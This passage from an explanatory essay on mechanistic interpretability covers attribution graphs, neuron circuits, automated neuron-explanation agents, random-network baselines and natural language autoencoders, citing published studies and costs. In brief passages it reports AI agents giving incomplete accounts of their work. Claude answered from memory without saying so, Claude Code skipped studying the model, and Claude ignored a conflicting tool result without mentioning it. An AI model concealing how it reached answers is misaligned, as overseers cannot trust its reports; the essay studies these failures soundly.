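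Christiano also thought the researchers had made the task unnecessarily hard. Their version ignored colour and copied the original's architecture. Chris Olah had avoided looking at the network while writing the first version. Christiano accepted this as a simple way to prevent cheating, but thought researchers should eventually compare their version with the original repeatedly and learn from each difference. He expected more work to produce much cleaner results, and suggested finishing the job as a good first project for someone new to the field.

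Even a perfect substitute would have shown only that explanations of the parts can be combined to explain a few early layers. The rest of InceptionV1 was unchanged, and nobody had to explain how it used the curves.

### Tracing one answer back through the model

Researchers who study language models usually start from one answer and work backwards, which lets them ignore connections that didn't affect it. This is called circuit tracing, and it has four steps:

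1. Choose a prompt and an output, such as "Austin" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is".
2. Attribute the output to the model's units. Work out how much each unit contributed to the score of "Austin", and how much earlier units contributed to that unit.
3. Prune the units and connections that contributed little.
4. Intervene on the remaining units in the real model, and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

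As a made-up example of attribution, suppose a "say Austin" unit adds 3 to the score of "Austin". Its input is 6, with 4 coming from a "Texas" unit and 2 from a "say a capital" unit. The "Texas" unit then gets credit for 2 of the 3 points, and the "say a capital" unit for the other 1. A researcher can divide the "Texas" unit's credit in the same way, and continue back to the words of the prompt.

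This works neatly only when contributions add up, but attention and activation functions are nonlinear. Researchers therefore freeze parts of the calculation at their values on the chosen prompt, such as the attention weights between each token and the earlier ones. The resulting explanation is for that prompt and may not apply to others.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used learned features as the units. They trained cross-layer transcoders to imitate all of a model's MLP blocks. When they substituted the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they added "error nodes" that supply whatever the features miss, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. Nobody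 can interpret the error nodes, but they show where the explanation is incomplete.

Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The graph becomes readable only after heavy pruning, as these figures for one prompt about an acronym show:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
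| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person can take in 27 nodes, but that graph leaves out two-fifths of what drives them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. For the Dallas prompt, they grouped related features by hand and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so Claude used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

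The best case for premise 5 is a study of how Claude writes rhymes. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the line that had to rhyme with "grab it". The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They had used explanations of the parts to learn something unexpected about the whole, then confirmed it on the real model. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

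Most attempts are less successful. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A trained person could sometimes spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking it could take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words.

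If each attempt takes two hours and only a quarter succeed, each successful explanation takes eight hours of work on average. At that rate, explaining every token of an answer with 10,000 tokens of written reasoning would take 80,000 hours, or 40 working years. Many of the explanations would be repetitive, and a person might care about only a few of the tokens, but it isn't always obvious in advance which ones.

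The interventions also suggest that longer explanations are less reliable. In the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they disturbed both the real model and its interpretable stand-in, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences compounded over the following layers. If that is typical, someone who has confirmed each step of a long explanation still needs to test the explanation as a whole.

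### The same approach with neurons

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) traced circuits through the model's own neurons. This avoids error nodes, because the neurons are exactly what the model uses. The researchers found two reasons why neurons had looked like poor units for circuits.

First, earlier comparisons had mistakenly treated each number in an MLP block's output as a neuron, when each is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

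The other reason was how researchers assigned credit. A common method, integrated gradients, changes an activation in small steps and averages the effect on the output. It can be noisy in deep models, and Arora and colleagues had to run the backward calculation ten times to use it. They switched to RelP, which needs only one.

For example, a SwiGLU neuron with a gate value of −1.28 and an input value of 2 has an activation of about −0.56. Swish is flat at −1.28, so a method that multiplies the gate value by the slope gives the gate value no credit. RelP instead treats the ratio of Swish's output to its input, 0.22, as a constant, which makes the activation −1.28 × 0.22 × 2. Counting the gate value and the input value separately would credit each with the full −0.56, so RelP halves both credits to make them add up to the activation.

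Arora and colleagues mainly tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of examples for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. They then kept the circuit, set everything outside it to its average activation, and measured the gap between the scores of the two verbs:

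faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with everything averaged) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything averaged)

If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. They also ran the test in reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping the rest. For a good circuit, this score should be close to 0, because the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without it.

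Circuits of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, which makes them about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two units, so these 200 come from more than two million. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. The result held when the researchers found the circuits without paired sentences, which matters because most interesting behaviours have no matching prompt that differs in just one respect.

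The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections among them, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Selecting the connections differently might reduce that number. But if choosing between "have" and "has" takes close to 100,000 connections, a short list of neurons is far from a complete explanation.

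Studying the circuit also changed the researchers' view of what some neurons do. One neuron had a machine-written label that began "words indicating qualities or categories". When the researchers looked at the examples that activated it most strongly, with the task in mind, they found that it fires on plural nouns in several languages. So people may have to revise their descriptions of the parts after they understand something about the whole.

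They also repeated the Dallas study, using the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. After they excluded 12 neurons that were active on almost everything, tracing picked out 257. They then selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude. Amplifying or reversing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but doing so to the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

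Finding the same steps in a different model, using different units, is good evidence that the steps are not just an artifact of Anthropic's features. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer, because the researchers already knew which groups they hoped to find and left 234 neurons out of their explanation. Their interventions show that the selected neurons influence the answer, but not that those neurons are enough to produce it.

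They got similar results on three other tasks. For sums of two numbers below 100, they found neurons that track each possible last digit of the answer, and one that tracks whether the answer is odd or even. They also traced how the model finds opposites in several languages and what it infers about its user. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

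### What remains when every part has a label

Circuit tracing usually explains what attention heads carried from one token to another, but not why they attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph omits the interesting step, in which the model searched for a word that had followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct.

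Explaining attention would bring back the problem of counting pairs. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one from each token. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens in every head.

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and a famous name suppresses them. By changing these features, Lindsey and colleagues got Claude to answer that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, played chess. But a graph of a question about Michael Jordan shows only active features, so it omits the suppressed ones. The researchers found them by comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones, which they could do only because they already suspected what to look for.

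Long reasoning causes a different problem. A model that reasons in writing reads its own earlier words, so tracing its final answer often leads back to those words and not to the question. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that methods which relate each generated word directly to the prompt miss the influence of the words in between. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that older methods also become extremely slow on long reasoning, and proposes a faster one. Because these methods assign credit to words, they can show which earlier sentence mattered, but not what happened inside the model at each step.

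Some behaviours may have no short explanation. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it, and their combined effect produces the correct answer. A person could understand and check every one of these rules and still have no shorter way to explain the behaviour than to list them all. Lindsey and colleagues came to a similar view of Claude in general, writing that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe its mechanisms faithfully.

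Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

### Grouping parts into larger parts

People understand computer chips by grouping transistors into adders and registers, and they might understand networks the same way. If researchers could sort Qwen3-32B's neurons into groups of 30, sort those groups into groups of 30, and so on, they would have about 55,000 groups at the first level, 1,800 at the second and 60 at the third. If they had to study only the pairs within each group, they would have about 25 million pairs instead of 1.3 trillion. At $0.50 a pair, that would cost about $12 million.

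Researchers already group parts when they explain individual prompts, as in the Dallas study. Sometimes only the group as a whole represents the concept they care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts. They think researchers probably need methods that learn features at several levels of generality at once.

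Grouping can also shorten written reasoning. *Global CoT analysis* sorted similar steps from many attempts at the same problem into shared groups, reducing traces that averaged 316 tokens to graphs that averaged 33 nodes. This works because the attempts are highly repetitive. The groups contain pieces of text, so the result doesn't show that the computations inside the model would group as neatly.

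The main objection is that each part of a network may not belong to just one group. In the study of image categories, the overlap between two categories' circuits ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%. One of the Texas features in Claude responds to law and government in Texas. For the question about Dallas, the researchers could group it with the other Texas features and ignore its connection to law, but for a question about courts it might belong with features for legal systems. If the right grouping changes from prompt to prompt, people would have to find it again each time, and grouping would save little work.

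Grouping also hides exceptions, since a summary such as "these 30 neurons represent Texas" leaves out whatever else each neuron does. Christiano's question about factored cognition is partly whether people can do without such details at every level. Ameisen and colleagues did their grouping by hand and say it is laborious and probably loses information.

A reader of Christiano's post suggested a way to find groups of neurons without labels. If two sets of neurons share little information, a person can understand one before understanding the other. Researchers could therefore measure how well one set's activations predict the other's and divide the network where the prediction is worst. Christiano wasn't sure how to interpret these measurements on their own, because two sets of neurons could be hard to predict from each other and still both be incomprehensible.

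The test that Christiano favoured for neurons would also work for groups of neurons. Researchers could write a short program from a group's description, replace the group with that program, and measure the model's performance on many kinds of text. If the model did as well as before, they could stop thinking about the individual neurons in that group.

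## Giving the interpreter's work to machines

A large model has too many groups of neurons for people to write such a program for each one by hand, so machines would have to do most of an interpreter's work: describing units, scoring the descriptions, designing experiments, explaining circuits and choosing what to study. Researchers have had language models try all of these, starting in 2023 with describing and scoring.

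### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This was the OpenAI project whose low scores helped turn researchers away from neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure for each neuron:

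1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Explain: show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what makes it fire.
3. Simulate: give another copy of GPT-4 only the description and some text, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Score: calculate the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

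The correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0. As a made-up example, suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to days of the week, and the test text has only five words:

| Word | Real activation | Simulated activation | (a − ā)(s − s̄) |
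|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 8 | 10 | 6 × 7 = 42 |
| in | 0 | 0 | −2 × −3 = 6 |
| Philadelphia | 2 | 0 | 0 × −3 = 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 5 | −2 × 2 = −4 |
| home | 0 | 0 | −2 × −3 = 6 |

The last column adds up to 50, and the squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the simulated ones. The score is 50 / √(48 × 80), or 0.81. The simulation missed "Philadelphia" and wrongly predicted "Thursday", but it still scores well because it got the strongest activation right.

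A more direct test is to put the simulated activations into the running model and measure how much its output changes, as Tigges and colleagues later did. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute that took much less compute. Because a description could help GPT-4 predict activations but mean little to a person, they also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

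Most descriptions scored badly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons elsewhere in the model. Its descriptions were also worse than ones written by people. Scores rose slowly with better explainer models and fell sharply when the model under study was larger.

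Bills and colleagues also used the same tools to look for better units than neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations more closely, and repeated. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So GPT-4 could describe a unit well if the researchers first adjusted the unit to fit the description. The comparison is unfair to neurons, though, because the researchers had optimised the directions for the score.

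The procedure also ignored a neuron's effect on the output. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. The "John" neuron, which fires on unrelated topics but always promotes the same name, would probably have scored badly too.

### Good scores for wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best of these descriptions, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that they counted as scoring at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the words and phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the words and phrases they fired on were matches. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" and not on "Thursday".

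These descriptions had scored well because the scoring texts rarely included anything that could prove them wrong. Each score came from ten texts, five chosen because the neuron fired strongly on them and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts mention 2001, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five random texts will. The description will usually get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

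The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. This included weak activations that are hard to describe and, judging by the ablations of Tigges and colleagues, often matter little. A higher cut-off might have made the descriptions look better.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions implied. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they could give the model a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its activation for another year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects. But if a model usually relies on many neurons for one fact, as Shone and Dunlap found, changing a single neuron would often leave the answer the same even if its description were correct. The result is therefore better evidence against editing a model by changing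 one well-labelled neuron than against the descriptions themselves.

Part of the trouble is that English is vague. People disagree, for example, about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for explanations. A program is also easier to check, because researchers can run it and compare its output with the real activations. But it may be harder for a person to read, and many concepts, such as sarcasm, are much easier to name than to program.

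### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so a machine's description can't be checked against it. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) instead made up more than 2,000 functions and asked language models to work out what they do. Some did arithmetic, some rearranged letters, and some imitated neurons, for instance by returning a high number for words related to road transport. Some functions had exceptions, such as one that returned a country's capital unless the country was in Asia. A model could run a function on any input it chose, look at the result and try another input.

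The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. To test descriptions of the neuron-like functions, a judge model had to use each one to pick the right example out of three, so guessing would score 33%. The table shows how GPT-4 did with and without experiments, and with and without ten starting examples, two of them relevant to the function:

| What GPT-4 had | Neuron-like functions | Factual relations |
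|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 56% | 78% |
| Examples only | 89% | 74% |
| Both | 89% | 92% |

The agent often had trouble finding relevant inputs. It tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids or The New York Times. Once it had two relevant examples, running experiments didn't help with the neuron-like functions but helped a lot with factual relations, some of which had exceptions to find.

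These functions are about as small as pieces can be, and each has a short, correct description, so the agent's failures can't be due to concepts being spread over too many parts. With a real neuron, researchers can supply relevant examples by searching a large body of text, as Bills and colleagues did, so the 56% is probably too pessimistic for real neurons.

The result also depends on how much detail the test requires. For the functions that rearrange letters, GPT-4's descriptions scored 82% with the judge, but the code it wrote reproduced the function exactly only 23% of the time. The judge can pick the right example from three using a description that is too vague to predict the function's output.

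### Agents that revise their explanations

Later agents start from examples and then run experiments. One of the first, MAIA, worked on image networks and could create or edit pictures to test what a unit responds to. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for artificial neurons with known labels, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to the ones people wrote.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that tests competing descriptions of a feature. They mainly used it on SAE features in Gemma 2 models, so the agent received ready-made units. For each candidate description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs the model on them. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, looks at where they did badly, and writes new descriptions.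 If two different descriptions do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

In one case, the original description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. All the agent's revisions mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. In another case, the agent couldn't narrow the meaning to either code and equations or medical research, so it reported more than one.

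Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each original description with four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. They report that a revision ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The French example shows that revision can help, but these percentages don't show that it usually does.

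### Explaining a circuit that someone has already found

To explain a circuit, an agent has to work out what each part does and how the parts together produce the behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) tested agents on this with 84 small transformers whose circuits were known. Other researchers had made these by compiling short programs into transformers, then training more natural-looking transformers to carry out the same steps in the same parts. One transformer takes a string of letters and outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP block detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

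Khan and colleagues gave their agent, HyVE, the list of parts in each circuit, five examples of inputs and outputs, and code for standard experiments. HyVE observes one part at a time, guesses its role and tests the guess by intervening on the part. If the test fails, it can try up to two more guesses. At the end, it gives each part one of five role labels, describes what the part does, and says what the whole circuit computes. Two language models graded the descriptions and the overall answers, and Khan and colleagues used the lower grade:

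| Model running HyVE | Correct role labels | Quality of descriptions | Circuit's task identified | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

The role labels are easier to guess than they look. The circuits have 43 attention heads and 120 MLP blocks, and the number of parts with each label suggests that 32 of the heads are "aggregators" and 72 of the MLP blocks are "mappers". If so, someone who called every head an aggregator and every MLP block a mapper would be right 64% of the time without running an experiment. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models earned only slightly more than half the available marks on them.

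People examined HyVE's work on 17 parts to find out where it went wrong. The three commercial models' first guesses nearly always followed from the observations, but their tests of those guesses were less reliable. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as wrong array shapes. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the guess.

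Khan and colleagues also tried the three commercial models on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. It has ten parts, whose roles the researchers worked out themselves. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, the best at identifying what the small circuits computed, got only one right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a part caused the answer because its activity was related to the answer. Some parts of this circuit look important but make little difference when researchers intervene on them. One circuit is a poor basis for ranking the models, but the results show that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

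The parts in this study are also much bigger than neurons, since each is an entire attention head or MLP block. In the small transformers, each part has a clear function because researchers trained it to have one. An MLP block in Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, and we have no reason to expect it to have only one function. HyVE's results therefore help us judge how well agents can explain parts with clear functions, but not whether large models contain such parts.

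### Choosing what to study

Someone still has to choose which of a model's many units to explain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automated part of this choice. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, their system compares activations on Spanish prompts with activations on other prompts. It keeps the features that are reliably more active on the Spanish prompts, after correcting for the number of features tested. In a trial on five groups of languages, this produced 571 to 3,394 candidates per group, and a language model then rejected at least 96% of them.

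They ran the same search on neurons in one of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, using 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python code. Gao and colleagues had identified four neurons in one layer that help the model close strings. The search found two of them in less than two minutes, while the manual analysis had taken about a day.

The two neurons the system missed seem to be the central ones in the small circuit for closing strings. The system compared strings with single quotation marks to strings with double quotation marks, so the neuron that responds to both didn't stand out. It missed the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds because it recorded a different quantity from the one Gao and colleagues studied.

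This kind of search can find only differences between groups that someone has thought to compare. In a safety test, a user asked for features related to explosives, and the system found one that affected whether Gemma refused a dangerous request. This could help someone who already suspects a particular problem, but people also want interpretability to reveal problems they haven't thought of. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave search without labelled groups to future work.

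### Agreement with published explanations

A naturally trained model has no original program to compare an agent's explanation with, so researchers often use a published human explanation instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a test of this approach on six published circuits, each with 8 to 64 parts. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of parts, 20 prompts and experimental tools. It described each part and grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job. A judge model then tried to match the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

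The agent did fairly well, using about 14 tool calls for each part. But a much simpler system, which wrote its description in one go from a fixed set of experimental results, did about equally well. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing the final answers didn't show what they added.

Claude may also have known some of the answers already. One of the circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this well-known circuit directly, it listed the attention heads involved and their roles from memory. During the test, it hadn't mentioned recognising the circuit, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and it made mistakes, so a reader could easily have thought it had reached its conclusions from the experiments alone. For some of the other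 circuits, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism without running experiments.

To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory can't fully explain Claude's accuracy. With less noise, accuracy hardly fell, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the real results.

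The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. In a test on 150 other texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks because its description differed from the published one.

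Khan and colleagues avoided the best-known circuit, but they found that an agent can still answer correctly without studying the model. They gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same information as HyVE. It identified the circuit's task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it never loaded the model and worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs.

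### Swapping attention heads

*Pitfalls* also proposes a test that doesn't need a human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers separately swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and the weights that determine what it copies. They averaged the two effects to get a distance between the heads. In a good grouping, heads should be close to the others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

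silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the score is −0.75, and the head is probably in the wrong group.

On the five circuits with reported scores, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent did better than chance and worse than people on all five circuits. But the human scores were also close to zero, so either people hadn't grouped the heads very well or the distance is a rough measure of what heads do.

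The second explanation is plausible, because two heads in different layers might do the same job on inputs in different forms, and swapping them would then damage the model anyway. The test also checks only the groups, so an agent could group two heads correctly but describe both wrongly. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept. For now, its main use may be to choose the best of several runs, since the agent's groupings varied a lot.

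### Explanations of untrained networks

Researchers can also check an interpretability method by giving it a network with nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues, who compare such findings to the apparent brain activity of a dead salmon, propose a formal test. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

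If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If five match it, p is 6/21, or about 0.29, and the result could easily have come from a network that had learned nothing.

Linear probes at every layer of BERT, an older language model, could distinguish positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and that information can survive a pass through random weights. This is probably also why SAE features from random networks can get good scores.

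Other findings pass the test. Méloux and colleagues used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on the random copies, so the trained layers had learned to do something with the geographical information in the embeddings.

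The same test would suit interpretability agents. If an agent confidently described mechanisms in random networks, its descriptions of trained ones would deserve little trust. Comparison with a random network is only a minimum standard, and Méloux and colleagues recommend choosing a comparison that fits the claim. To test whether a circuit comes from the later stages of training, for example, researchers could compare the finished model with a partly trained one.

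More than one explanation may pass these tests. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher removes B, the network still works, which suggests that A produces the output. Removing A instead gives the same evidence for B. The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simple circuits can't decide between them.

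A different experiment shows that neither A nor B is the whole explanation. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to be 1, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out A as the whole explanation in the same way. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the possible explanations. An agent run twice could therefore reach different conclusions even if every experiment was sound. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, not just the one the method happened to find.

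### Why the machines fail

Many of these failures have causes other than networks not dividing neatly, so they aren't evidence about decomposition. GPT-4 failed on FIND's tiny functions because it chose unhelpful inputs, and GPT-5.4 lost much of the benefit of its well-designed tests because its code crashed. Better models and tools should reduce both problems. The low scores of 2023 are harder to interpret. Goodfire's agents, which could run experiments on each neuron, did much better, which suggests that a weak explainer was part of the cause. But Goodfire also studied a newer and very different model, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the explainer.

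Checking seems to be the harder problem. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who graded descriptions against a known answer agreed closely (kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This supports the part of premise 2 about checking, at least when people have an answer to check against. It is less clear that people can reliably produce that answer, since some published explanations of natural circuits fail on new text. Without a reliable answer, researchers need explanations that yield predictions about new experiments, and a way to check that the agent hasn't just remembered or guessed the result.

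Premise 4, that explaining every piece is affordable, looks fairly safe. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent cost $0.0061 per feature with GPT-4o mini, about 34 times the cost of a single description. They estimate less than $0.13 with GPT-5.4, but scaling the measured cost by the price difference between the models gives about $0.41. At that rate, explaining all 1,638,400 neurons in Qwen3-32B would cost about $670,000. Repeating the work on 20 random copies would bring the total to about $14 million, though researchers could save most of that by testing a sample. These figures exclude the cost of the time people spend checking, which cheaper models alone won't reduce.

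The evidence for premise 3, that machines can take over small, checkable tasks, is encouraging but limited to pieces that someone else supplied. Bills and colleagues supplied neurons, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando mostly supplied SAE features, and the two circuit studies supplied lists of the relevant parts. None of these agents had to decide how to divide a network. If a large model doesn't divide into suitable pieces, agents that explain pieces well will be much less useful, however cheap they are.

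## Automated interpretability without dividing the network into small pieces

The agents that explain neurons and circuits need someone to supply the neurons or circuits first. Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 don't need either. Each turns the residual stream at one token into words, so they help test whether automated interpretability requires dividing the network into small pieces.

### Turning an activation into text and back

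A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but with a few paragraphs of English in the middle instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five snippets of text describing it.
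- The reconstructor receives only that text, and outputs a list of numbers meant to match the original activation.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The two modules train together. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to the real activation. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it outputs words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the most accurate reconstructions.

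This objective does not reward readable text. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first show Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Before joint training, they train both modules on these guesses, which gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point.

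### From odd behaviour to its cause

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian early in the prompt, before the user brought up vodka. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. They did not need to know which neurons represented the user's native language, or even think of asking about it.

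In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. To check this, the researchers traced an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The researchers got their hypothesis from the NLA, but their evidence for the mechanism came from a method that divides the model into features.

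Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the "grab it" rhyme, the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

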